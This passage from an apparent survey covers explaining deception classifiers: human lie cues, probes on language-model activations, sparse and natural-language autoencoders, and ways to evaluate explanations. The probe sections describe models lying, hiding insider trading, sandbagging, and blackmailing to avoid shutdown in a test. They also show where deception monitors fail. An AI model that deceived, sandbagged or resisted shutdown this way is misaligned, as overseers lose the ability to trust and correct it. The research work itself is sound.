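The usual linguistic cues had negligible and statistically insignificant correlations with deception in all three collections. Some cues were significant in other English datasets, but the effects were small and different cues were significant in different datasets. Models that did well on established datasets performed close to chance on the new ones. Large language models tended to call most arguments honest, and their stated reasons often relied on whether an argument was factually correct or contained personal opinions. When prompted to reason step by step, they tended to call arguments deceptive instead.

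This is strong evidence against a universal verbal sign of lying, but weaker evidence about alibis and insurance claims. The stakes were low. Also, arguing for a view one doesn't hold is a familiar exercise that need not involve any memory of an event, so theories about how people describe invented events barely apply to it.

Loconte and Kleinberg (2025), in *When lies are mostly truthful*, came closer to those cases. They asked 1,042 people to describe a recent event in their lives honestly and to write another version with lies that would bring some advantage. One participant described a real car accident, then added a badly hurt leg to increase the compensation. The participants marked their own lies, and they based 36% of these lies on their own past experiences. The lies made up about a third of the words in the false versions.

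The best model, a language model fine-tuned on these statements, was 64% accurate. Word counts gave 55%, and 26 features drawn from theories of deception gave 58%. Another language model, which had been 79% accurate on three earlier datasets, was only 56% accurate here. The best model did better when a statement contained more lies, as expected if the true parts hide the false ones. A single label for a whole statement also makes explanations less precise, because the detector may highlight words in the claimant's true account of the accident as signs of lying.

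### Learned cues and psychological evidence

Psychologists expect lies to sound different from true accounts. Inventing a story takes mental effort, so liars may use simpler language. They may distance themselves from the story by avoiding "I" and "my". Their accounts may also include fewer sights, sounds, times and places than accounts of remembered events, and they may leave out details that someone could check.

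| Cue | Prediction for lies | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| First-person words | Fewer | Fewer in individualistic cultures, more in collectivistic ones, according to the literature that Velutharambath and colleagues review |
| Third-person words | More | Fewer "he" and "she" words in false versions, in the study by Loconte and Kleinberg |
| Sensory and checkable details | Fewer | No significant overall difference in the same study |
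| Frequent blinking | A possible sign of strain | More common in truthful courtroom clips, in the counts by Pérez-Rosas and colleagues |

The cues that do appear are weak. In Loconte and Kleinberg's study, the strongest word category, social words, differed between true and false versions by about a quarter of a standard deviation. By the conversion in Loconte and colleagues' review, a classifier relying only on a difference of that size would classify about 55% of statements correctly. In earlier syntheses, accuracy was about 60% for the presence of checkable details and 68% for the best combination of cues.

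Interviewers can make the differences larger by using techniques that increase the mental effort of lying. These techniques averaged 71% accuracy, against 56% for standard interviews. They change what the speaker says, which a classifier can't do to an existing statement. Many of the results for manual methods come from tests on the same cases that researchers used to develop the methods, so the true figures may be lower.

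A cue that works on average can also be unfair to some speakers. Velutharambath and colleagues cite research in which honest people speaking a second language gave simpler, less detailed accounts that resembled lies. A border guard who treated simplicity as a sign of lying would therefore tend to suspect travellers because of their limited command of the language.

Facial evidence is harder to compare with theory because of how the annotators recorded it. One popular theory concerns micro-expressions, which are brief, involuntary facial movements. The annotators of the courtroom clips listed a gesture only if it dominated the clip, so their data leave out these brief movements. A high rank for eyebrows in those data is therefore not evidence for or against the theory.

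### How to check a named cue

The word "my" counted towards deception in Ott and colleagues' hotel-review classifier, although the theory of distancing predicts that liars will use it less. The theory may not apply to hotel reviews, or "my" may reflect the style of paid workers. A developer would have to find out which before presenting the word as a sign of lying.

The developer could start with statements verified as honest or deceptive. For example, researchers could use one website to recruit guests with proof of a stay, then ask some to review the hotel honestly and others to write the opposite of what they thought. People who had not stayed there could supply invented reviews. If "my" were still more common in the lies, where the reviews came from could not be the reason. Such controlled studies are less realistic than scraped reviews or real trials, so a good result would need to be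 confirmed in a natural setting.

It also helps to train the same classifier to predict the suspected confound. Soldner and colleagues did this for the source of honest reviews, and Mambreyan and Punskaya did it for sex. If "my" separates honest Mechanical Turk reviews from honest TripAdvisor reviews, its weight in the lie detector may reflect where a review came from rather than whether it is a lie.

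The cue should also point the same way, toward lying or toward truth, in new data. To test this, the developer should keep the trained model unchanged and compare how often "my" appears in new lies and new truths, because overall accuracy can stay high even if a particular cue fails. The new data also need to be free of the original data's flaw. Mambreyan and Punskaya found a sex bias in a second video collection, Bag-of-Lies, so a detector that had learned to recognise women could seem to work there if the two biases were in the same direction.

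Agreement with theory counts for more if researchers record the prediction, including its direction, before they look at the results. Otherwise they can too easily find a theory that fits. Loconte and Kleinberg's false versions contained more words from a category that includes both "but" and "not". One theory predicts that liars will use "but" less, and another that they will use "not" more, so the same result could count against the first theory or in favour of the second. Loconte and colleagues recommend registering the question, the model and the test in advance. If "my" failed these checks, the developer could still truthfully report that the word raised a review's score, but would have no grounds for saying that liars use it more.

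## Deception classifiers that read a language model's internal activity

People's lies leave weak and changeable traces in their words. When a language model gives a deceptive answer, researchers can examine more than its words, because they can record every number the model computes as it writes. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on these numbers. A linear probe uses a weighted sum, as the hotel-review classifier does, but instead of words such as "my", it weights items such as the 2,017th number in the fifteenth layer, which has no meaning a person would recognise. Barbiero and colleagues define interpretability in terms of inputs that are familiar to the user, so a probe fails their definition however simple its formula.

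### Training and scoring a probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries. To build a deception probe, researchers collect honest and deceptive responses, record the activations at one layer and fit one weight for each number in the list. The weighted sum of the activations, converted to a number between 0 and 1, is the estimated probability of deception. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the estimate depends on how far a response's activations lie along it. A mass-mean probe calculates its weights without fitting, by subtracting the average activations of the honest responses from those of the deceptive ones.

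The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

Labels for a model's lies need as much care as labels for human lies. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) used responses that another language model had graded as honest, ambiguous or deceptive, and dropped the ambiguous ones. Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of lies told by open models, counts an answer as a lie if it contradicts a belief the model has shown elsewhere. That is better ground truth than most human studies have, although "belief" here means little more than answering consistently.

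A high AUROC can suggest three different things, each of which needs its own test: that the activations contain information about deception, that the probe's direction represents deception, or that the model uses that direction when it produces a lie.

### Whether the information is there

With 4,096 weights, a probe can almost always fit a thousand examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. Success on held-out responses is better evidence, but the probe may still have learned the task from incidental details. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks as a check. For a deception probe, a developer could give each scenario an arbitrary label, "red" or "blue", and train a second probe to predict the colour of new responses to the same scenarios. If the second probe did nearly as well as the deception probe, the high AUROC would be weak evidence that the first had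 detected deception, because a probe of that size could learn any fact about those scenarios.

Even a clear pass shows only that someone with labelled examples can extract the information. It doesn't show what else varies along the probe's direction.

### Whether the direction stands for deception

A direction that represents deception should also detect kinds of lies that were absent from the training data. In early 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published probes for strategic deception. One design added the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and the answer "No", then read the activations at that point. They reported that it separated deceptive from control responses almost perfectly. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested this design, with different training data, on four kinds of lies from Liars' Bench, and its AUROC ranged from 0.12 to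 0.55.

Ordinary probes did better on only some lies. Moustafa and colleagues trained them on data that included 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration. They took activations from a fifth and two-thirds of the way through Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The last column of the table gives an approximate ceiling from a probe that was trained on the same kind of lie and reads the activations after the added question.

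| Lie told by the model | AUROC, early layer | AUROC, later layer | Trained on the same lie, later layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims a false identity, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denies knowing how to do a hazardous task | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The AUROC of 0.13 in the last row means the lie outscored the honest answer only 13% of the time, much worse than guessing. Reversing the probe's sign would give 0.87, but only someone with labelled examples of this lie would know to do that. At the standard threshold, the probe caught at most 1% of these lies, though it caught over 90% of the false claims about identity.

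Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents a plain fabrication and a false denial of dangerous knowledge in opposite ways. But the probe may instead have learned something that only correlated with honesty in its training data, such as a cautious tone. That would also explain the result, because a model that denies knowing how to make a weapon sounds cautious. Under either explanation, "deceptive" is the wrong label for what the score measures in this setting.

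No simple change to the method fixed this. Using the later layer improved results on the first two types of lie but worsened them on the third. Probes that could combine activations in pairs were not consistently better. The best type of lie to train on depended on the test set and the layer, and training on a mixture of all three types never worked best. Moustafa and colleagues ran no significance tests, so the smaller differences may be noise.

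Yoo and Skapars found that a better direction can exist in the same activations. They trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on three other kinds of deception. The AUROC was 0.71 when a simulated trader hid its use of inside information in a report, 0.87 when the trader hid it under questioning, and 0.61 when the model deliberately did badly on a test, which is called sandbagging.

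They then broke the role-play activations down into principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and kept the top 100. Probes trained directly on the new kinds of deception, using only these components, reached 0.87 to 0.95, so the components contained the information needed to detect them. Next they searched for the subset of components on which a probe trained on role-play would transfer best. With 8 to 15 components, that probe reached about 0.93 on the reports and 0.83 on sandbagging, but these figures are an upper bound because the search used labels from the new data. A probe limited to the components that the role-play probe weighted most heavily did no better than the full probe. A developer who used those heavily weighted components to explain the probe's output would be describing the training scenarios more than deception.

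Verbal descriptions worked better than weights. For each component, a language model read the eight responses with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described the contrast and rated how well it would carry over to other settings. A probe restricted to the 19 top-rated components scored 0.88 on the reports and 0.66 on sandbagging, without using any labels from those settings. The descriptions therefore helped predict which components would work on unfamiliar lies, although the gain on sandbagging was small and the experiment covered only one model. Few studies test descriptions this directly, but Yoo and Skapars did not test whether altering a component changed the model's behaviour.

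### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

To test whether the model uses some information, researchers remove it and see whether the output changes. Researchers using an earlier method, amnesic probing, removed whole properties and found that a probe's accuracy in reading a property need not match the property's importance to the task. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) looks inside a single probe.

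They first needed readable parts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a list of activations as a sum of entries from a large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₖdₖ

Each d is a direction, called a sparse feature, and f is how active the feature is. Nearly all the f's are zero for any one input. Each feature's contribution to a probe's score is then

f × (w·d)

where w is the probe's list of weights and w·d is the feature's alignment with the probe. In an invented case, a feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activity of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the score, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activity of 4 adds 1.2.

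Tiwari and colleagues instructed Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true or false. Their probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They ranked 16,384 sparse features by alignment with the probe, and again by how strongly a small change in each feature would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200. They then subtracted groups of 16 features from the model's activations and let the model finish its answer.

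| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Model most sensitive to them | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the most aligned features changed half as many answers as removing the features high in both rankings, even though it disturbed the probe's score more and took away more than twice as much of the activations. The size of the disturbance therefore can't explain the difference. The gap was narrower on statements that weren't used to make the rankings, where removing features high in both rankings changed 12.2% of answers and removing features high only in the probe's ranking changed 8.5%.

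The result in the top row complicates the claim in the paper's title. Tiwari and colleagues chose those features only for their contribution to the probe's score, and removing them changed almost as many answers as removing the probe's whole direction, which changed 18.1%. The mistake is to judge features by how closely they align with the probe's direction while ignoring how active they are. People make a similar mistake when they interpret attention weights without multiplying them by the values. An explanation of a probe's classification should list how much each feature contributed to the score.

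Another of their checks shows how arbitrary the list of features used to explain a probe's output can be. An ordinary logistic probe was at least 98% accurate on its training data however heavily they penalised large weights, but under the heaviest penalty, only about four of its top 30 sparse features matched those of the unpenalised version. This is an example of the Rashomon effect, in which similarly accurate models rely on different features, in probes of a language model's internal activity.

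The experiment also tests lying less directly than its setting suggests. The probe detects whether a statement is true, so its output can indicate honesty only when compared with the model's answer. In a sample of 800 statements, the model answered "True" 710 times before any intervention and its accuracy was 40%, so it did not lie consistently. When the researchers removed the features high in both rankings, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell to 33%. The features therefore influence how readily the model answers "True". Tiwari and colleagues accept that removing them did not restore honesty, and that they have not shown a general mechanism for deception.

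### Labels for sparse features

Sparse features would explain a classifier's decisions better than raw activations if their labels were accurate. Training produces features without labels, because it optimizes the autoencoder only to reconstruct activations from few features. A person or a language model then labels each feature by reading the texts on which it is most active and describing what they have in common. Researchers test the label by using it to predict where else the feature will be active. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a label can pass this test by describing something that merely accompanies the feature's real role, and then fail when the data change.

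Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features in the company's Claude models that both respond to the word "green" and both favour green-related output. Both are active when the model is asked for the colour of grass. Suppressing one changes the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other doesn't change it, because that feature feeds into features for the numerical colour codes used in programming. When the model is asked for the code for green, suppressing that second feature changes the answer to the code for blue.

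Anthropic's researchers assembled ten such groups of look-alike features and asked a language model to pick the one in each group that affected the answer. They scored its rankings from 0 (the right feature always first) to 1 (always last), so random ordering would average 0.5. The model scored 0.457 when it was shown the texts that activated each feature most. Its score improved to 0.381 when it was also shown the features that each one feeds into. The result is preliminary because there were so few groups, but it suggests that people can learn very little about what a feature does from the texts that activate it, which are the usual basis for labels.

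The same problem arose with "desperation" features in a test where an AI assistant could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Several features looked relevant, but only one made the model blackmail when boosted, and the others had no effect. That one fed into features about acting on desperation, while the others fed into features about discussing it. A monitor that relied on the label alone could flag a conversation about a desperate character in a novel.

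Sparse features also did not improve detection. In Gemma-2-27B, Moustafa and colleagues' logistic probe averaged 0.50 across the four kinds of lie on ordinary activations and 0.48 on sparse features. The dictionary of sparse features is also only an approximation, and the one Tiwari and colleagues used missed about a fifth of the signal, measured by normalised squared error. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata objects to studying a second model at all and proposes as a working hypothesis that most of a network's own neurons are readable. If he is right, developers could avoid the problem Rudin sees in explained black boxes, which is that there are two models to check.

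### Text that identifies a state without explaining it

A newer tool replaces the dictionary with ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the language model. The verbaliser turns a list of activations into a short description, and the reconstructor turns the description back into activations. They train the pair together to minimise

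‖original activations − reconstructed activations‖²

In the Claude models studied, the reconstructions recovered roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. The descriptions became more informative during training, although the objective did not explicitly reward faithfulness.

Šekrst and Geld argued in October 2026 that successful reconstruction shows only that a description identifies the internal state. Suppose a description links a state to apologetic words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", then adds that the model is trying to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list of words, in which case the claim about softening bad news could be false or missing without affecting the score. Even if the claim improves the score, that shows only that it moved the reconstruction closer to the original, not that it is true.

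They contrast reconstruction with an experiment in which a model was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers hypothesized that the model first represents Texas and then answers "Austin". When they replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the answer became "Sacramento". If the hypothesis had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed in that way. Reconstruction never tests a claim about an internal state's role like this.

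Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have evidence that the descriptions are connected to the model's behaviour. While the model was writing a rhyming couplet, it planned, according to the description, to end the line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse", reconstructed activations from both versions of the description and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the line then ended with "mouse". In another test, they edited a description so that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward, and the model's answers changed too. They take this as evidence that the description reveals what the model believes before it chooses. Šekrst and Geld accept that the internal state affects the choice, but they think the test leaves open whether that state is a belief, a representation of the task instructions or a disposition towards a particular output.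 They raise a similar doubt about descriptions of the model as believing it is being tested. The state behind such a description changed when researchers made prompts more realistic, but a state that tracked only how artificial a prompt looked would also have changed.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating the descriptions as hypotheses, looking for recurring themes and confirming them by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that such confirmation is least available for hidden aims and strategic deception, the cases people want the tool for. They propose reporting what identifies a state separately from what the state supposedly does, and marking the second part as unverified until someone has changed the state and observed the model. Developers should also publish how often the descriptions invent details that can be checked against the input, a rate that did not fall during training.

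Developers already use such tools. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team has moved from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that should pay off within about 18 months. This is partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the output may miss more. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic now runs monitors in production based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. If such a monitor reports that a model is "hiding an error from the user", an investigator can check the transcript for the error, but needs an intervention or other independent evidence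 to support the claim that the model was hiding it.

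## Plausibility and simulatability: how people are asked to judge explanations

A faithful explanation still fails if its reader can't understand it. Few claims officers, for example, could make sense of the hotel-review classifier's thousands of weights. Researchers mainly test understanding by asking people how convincing an explanation seems (plausibility) or by asking them to predict what the model will do (simulatability).

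### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into three levels by who takes part and what they do.

In an application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. To test an insurer's lie detector this way, claims officers would decide claims with and without its explanations, and the researchers would count the false claims they caught and the honest claimants they accused. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend comparing the machine's explanations with ones people write for each other. They consider this kind of evaluation the strongest evidence, but it takes experts' time. For a lie detector, it also requires claims already known to be true or false.

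In a human-grounded evaluation, ordinary people do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. For example, online workers might read hotel reviews and guess how the classifier labelled them. This is cheaper than testing on the real task and allows larger samples. It suits general questions, such as which explanation format people understand fastest under time pressure. Its weakness is that it assumes the simplified task resembles the real one in the ways that matter.

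A functionally grounded evaluation uses a formal proxy for understanding, such as the number of rules in a list, instead of testing people. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this works best after experiments with people have validated the proxy. Without such experiments, a developer who cuts a list from twelve rules to six hasn't shown that the shorter list is easier to understand.

They complained that most evaluations at the time relied on "you'll know it when you see it", and asked whether all types of model called interpretable are equally interpretable. At least one comparison suggests they are not. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (2018) describes an experiment in which people understood decisions faster and more accurately from a set of independent if-then rules than from a rule list. The order of the rules in a rule list matters, so the reader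 has more to keep in mind.

### Ratings

The simplest method is to ask people to score an explanation. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) asked participants to answer the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" on a scale from 1 to 7. They told participants to give a high score to an explanation that showed the model's reasons, even if the model was wrong.

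A forced choice between two explanations avoids the problem that some people give mostly sixes and others mostly threes. But the preferred explanation may still be poor, and the result depends on what it was compared with. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found papers that had compared a new method with an obviously worse explanation, such as one with grammatical errors. In other papers, participants were just asked whether they found the output explainable, yes or no.

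Many of the papers also didn't say who the raters were or whether they knew the researchers. A colleague who can tell which explanations come from the new method has a motive to prefer them. Blind review addresses this bias by mixing explanations from different methods and hiding their origin. For a lie detector, hiding the correct label would also help, because a reviewer who knows the verdict was wrong may mark down an accurate account of how the model reached it.

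Blinded reviewers may still lack the expertise to judge an explanation. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that technical terms in a medical explanation may impress a layperson where a doctor would spot flawed reasoning. They want researchers to record raters' expertise and interpret the scores accordingly. That advice is harder to follow in deception detection, where it is unclear who the experts are. The three people who tried to spot the fakes among Ott and colleagues' hotel reviews did little better than guessing, so there wouldn't be much reason to trust their opinion of what gives a fake away.

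Researchers usually have several people rate the same explanations and report how well they agree. The raw percentage can be misleading. Suppose two reviewers each read 100 written reasons from a lie detector and mark them as convincing or unconvincing, with these invented results:

| | Second reviewer: convincing | Second reviewer: unconvincing |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: convincing | 82 | 8 |
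| First reviewer: unconvincing | 8 | 2 |

They agree on 84 of the 100. But each of them calls 90% of the reasons convincing, so they would often agree even if they were marking at random. The expected rate of chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each reviewer had called only half of the reasons convincing, chance agreement would be 0.5, and the same 84% would give a kappa of 0.68. Kappa is low in the example because the reviewers hardly ever agree on which reasons are bad, which is what a developer would most like to know. For scales with more than two points, weighted versions of kappa count 6 versus 7 as a smaller disagreement than 1 versus 7.

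Raters can also agree because they share a mistaken belief. Suppose a classifier labels a hotel review deceptive. One explanation is that the writer is vague and avoids personal detail. Another is that the review contains "Chicago" once and "my" twice. Most readers would probably prefer the first because it fits a common belief about how liars write, although the second describes what the classifier did. Such ratings mainly measure how closely an explanation matches what the reader already believed.

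Herrewijnen and colleagues note that language models tend to agree with their users, and that developers train them to give coherent, helpful answers. Both factors should also raise people's ratings of explanations written by these models, whether or not the explanations are accurate.

### Overlap with passages that people marked

Another way to measure plausibility is to have people mark the words that justify the correct label, then compare their marks with the model's rationale. If M is the set of words the model highlights and H is the set a person marked, then |M ∩ H| is the number of words in both, and the usual scores are

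precision = |M ∩ H| / |M|

recall = |M ∩ H| / |H|

F1 = 2 × |M ∩ H| / (|M| + |H|)

If the model highlights 10 words and the person marked 12, with 6 in common, precision is 0.60, recall is 0.50 and F1 is 0.55. F1 combines precision and recall because a model can get perfect recall by highlighting the whole review, or perfect precision by highlighting a single word that the person very likely marked. A related measure divides the shared words by all the words that either side marked, here 6 out of 16. DeYoung and colleagues apply it to whole passages and count an overlap above one half as a match, so that a model isn't penalized for starting a phrase one word late.

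The attraction is cost, since one set of marks can score any number of new methods, although the score says little about faithfulness.

A basic objection is that the same label may have several good reasons. Suppose a guest's review complains about a rude receptionist and a forty-minute wait, and the task is to judge whether it is negative about the service. One annotator marks the sentence about the receptionist, and another marks the sentence about the wait. A model that highlights the wait gets an F1 of 1 against the second annotator and 0 against the first. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of hate speech, where annotators' backgrounds and values affect both the label they choose and the reasons they give. They argue that using a single reference makes one legitimate view the standard for everybody.

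One remedy is to collect marks from several people and score the model against whichever set it matches best. The score then rises with the number of annotators, so models can be compared fairly only if that number is the same for each. Measuring how well the annotators match one another also helps. If their average F1 is 0.5, a model that scores 0.5 agrees with them about as well as another person would.

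For most lie detection data, nobody has a sound basis for marking the passages. The statements that Loconte and Kleinberg collected are an exception, because the liars marked their own lies. Overlap with those marks would show whether a detector highlights the false parts of a story, which measures real-world validity more than plausibility. But low overlap wouldn't prove the detector wrong, since a liar might also change how they tell the true parts.

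### Predicting what the model will do

Prediction tests ask people for answers that can be marked right or wrong, rather than for opinions. In forward simulation, a person sees a new input and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person first sees an input, the model's output and an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose then asking what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Hase and Bansal instead show an altered input and ask the person to predict the model's output for it, which is easier to score.

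The result of interest is the improvement:

simulation gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without them

The subtraction matters because people can often predict a model without understanding it. If a classifier is right nine times out of ten on an easy task, anyone who does the task well will also predict the classifier well.

An explanation may also give away the answer. LIME's display can include its predicted probability for each class, from which a participant can read the model's prediction. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that had tested people on the same cases that were explained to them. Their own forward test used different cases for explanation and testing. Participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, predicted its output for 16 or 32 new cases, studied the same 16 examples again with explanations, and then predicted the new cases a second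 time. In both kinds of test, the model was right on half of the cases, so nobody could succeed by working out the true label. Participants also had to answer every question, because otherwise a method whose explanations cover only a few easy cases would look better than it is.

Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement in the second round to the explanations. This seems to give the explanations too much credit, because participants also saw the examples and tried the questions a second time. A group that repeated the exercise without explanations would have shown how much practice contributes.

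### What people could predict

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 responses from 32 undergraduates with some training in computing or statistics. One neural network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw five kinds of explanation: LIME's weighted features, "anchors" (words or conditions that nearly guarantee the prediction when present), prototypes (similar stored examples), step-by-step edits that flip the prediction, and a composite of all four. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, and the average rating out of 7.

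| Explanation | Film reviews: change | Film reviews: rating | Income: change | Income: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | 4.8 | +11.3 | 5.4 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | 3.9 | +5.0 | 5.0 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 | 4.5 | +1.7 | 4.2 |
| Edits that flip the verdict | −1.9 | 3.9 | +5.3 | 4.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 | 4.5 | +0.3 | 5.1 |

Only LIME's gain on the income records was statistically significant, with a margin of error of about 9 points either way. When the data were split by type of test instead, prototypes improved counterfactual simulation by 9.5 points, with a similar margin. These are two positive results out of twenty comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. The wide margins also mean the experiment could have missed real benefits. No method clearly helped on text, which is what a lie detector would usually classify.

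The ratings gave little indication of which explanations improved participants' predictions. On the income records, participants gave the composite the second-highest rating, but it improved their predictions by almost nothing. Hase and Bansal also checked individual answers on the film reviews. There, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in the chance of a correct prediction of between -2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, so a modest connection is still possible.

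One of their examples shows how an accurate explanation can leave people unable to predict the network's output. The network had classified a sentence about a "bittersweet film" as positive, and the anchor was the word "bittersweet". The altered sentence replaced it with "teary" and changed two other words. The anchor described what happens when "bittersweet" is present, so it didn't help once the word was gone. LIME gave small weights to all the changed words, which suggested that the classification would stay the same, but the classification flipped. Only 7 of 13 answers were correct.

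If post-hoc explanations of neural networks are hard to use, a simple model might do better. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated New York apartment prices with a linear model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but the model was presented with either two features or eight, and either with its weights visible or as a black box. In the first two experiments, participants guessed the model's prediction before seeing it, and the researchers measured how far off they were.

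As expected, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model came closest to predicting the model's output. People who saw all eight weights did worst, behind even those who saw no weights. The researchers suspect information overload. Publishing every weight of a word-based lie detector could therefore make its output harder to predict. Better prediction also did not lead to better use of the model. Participants followed the two-feature model with visible weights no more closely than the eight-feature black box, and those who saw weights were worse at correcting one large mistake by the model.

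In 2020, Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared simplified tasks with real ones. In one online experiment, people predicted an AI system's answer from its explanation, and in another they made the decision themselves with the system's help. The results of the prediction task did not carry over to the decision task. People's reports of trust and preference didn't predict how well they decided either. A good score in a simulation test is therefore evidence that people can anticipate the model, but researchers need a separate experiment to find out whether that helps people decide.

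Prediction tests are still useful for choosing between designs. Additive models, which draw one curve per feature, can't show that a feature's effect depends on another feature. The usual solution is to add a heatmap for each pair of interacting features. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes drawing several curves for the same feature instead. In a model of bicycle rentals, for example, the hour of the day gets one curve for working days and another for days off. In an online study, 25 people answered questions about how changing the hour would affect the prediction. They got 54% right with the curves and 34% with the heatmaps. They also found the curves easier to use and felt more confident with them.

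The figures come from two questions per display, or 50 answers each, so the difference is 27 correct answers with the curves against 17 with the heatmaps. Most of it comes from a question about how long it takes for the prediction to fall by 50 rentals, which 10 people answered correctly with the curves and 3 with the heatmaps. Everyone saw the curves first, after five warm-up questions about curves from an artificial model, and had no warm-up for the heatmaps. Tiredness could also have lowered the heatmap scores, while practice with the questions could have raised them. The paper acknowledges that the order was not balanced. Unfamiliarity is harder to blame for the results of the 13 participants who rated themselves as advanced or expert, because heatmaps are standard tools for them, yet their gap was even wider, at 65% against 31%. Assigning half of the participants to see the heatmaps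 first would settle much of the doubt without requiring more participants.

### When a program does the predicting

Recruiting people is slow, so some researchers have a program make the predictions. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trains a software agent to predict a model's behavior from its explanations, and compares the agent's performance with people's, including Hase and Bansal's participants. The aim is to identify promising explanations before testing them on people. If the agent fails, that suggests the explanation lacks the necessary information. Success is weaker evidence that the explanation would help people, because a program can keep track of eight weights, which is apparently too many for a person.

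When explanations are in ordinary language, a language model can be the predictor. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had three small open models answer a question about a Wikipedia passage. A larger model then predicted their answers to another question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. Some explanations came from the models themselves. For the others, the researchers used an attribution method to identify the parts of the passage that most influenced each answer, then turned the results into sentences in several ways. The gains from adding an explanation are in percentage points of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer, and each range covers the three models.

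| Explanation of the first answer | Gain |
|---|---|
| Names the most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Quotes the most influential sentence in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Rewords the selected evidence fluently | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Justification the model wrote after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Reasoning the model wrote before answering | 18.4 to 24.0 |

Single words did not help, which suggests that explanations made of a few highlighted words may not help either, although answering questions differs from classifying a text. Human raters would probably prefer the fluent rewording to the stiff template, but the rewording was much less useful. Hong and Roth conclude that the information in an explanation matters more than its style.

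Written reasoning still helped when Hong and Roth gave the predictor one model's reasoning and asked it to predict a different model. Llama-3-8B's reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0 points in predicting Llama itself and by an average of 18.2 points in predicting the other two models. About three-quarters of the gain therefore came from information about the passage and the question that would help in predicting any competent model, and only the rest was specific to Llama.

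Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, controlled for this in a larger study of 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model made yes-or-no judgements about cases from seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained them. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a real case from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. There were 7,000 such pairs. Because a predictor that is already 90% accurate has little room to improve, they report the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved:

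normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

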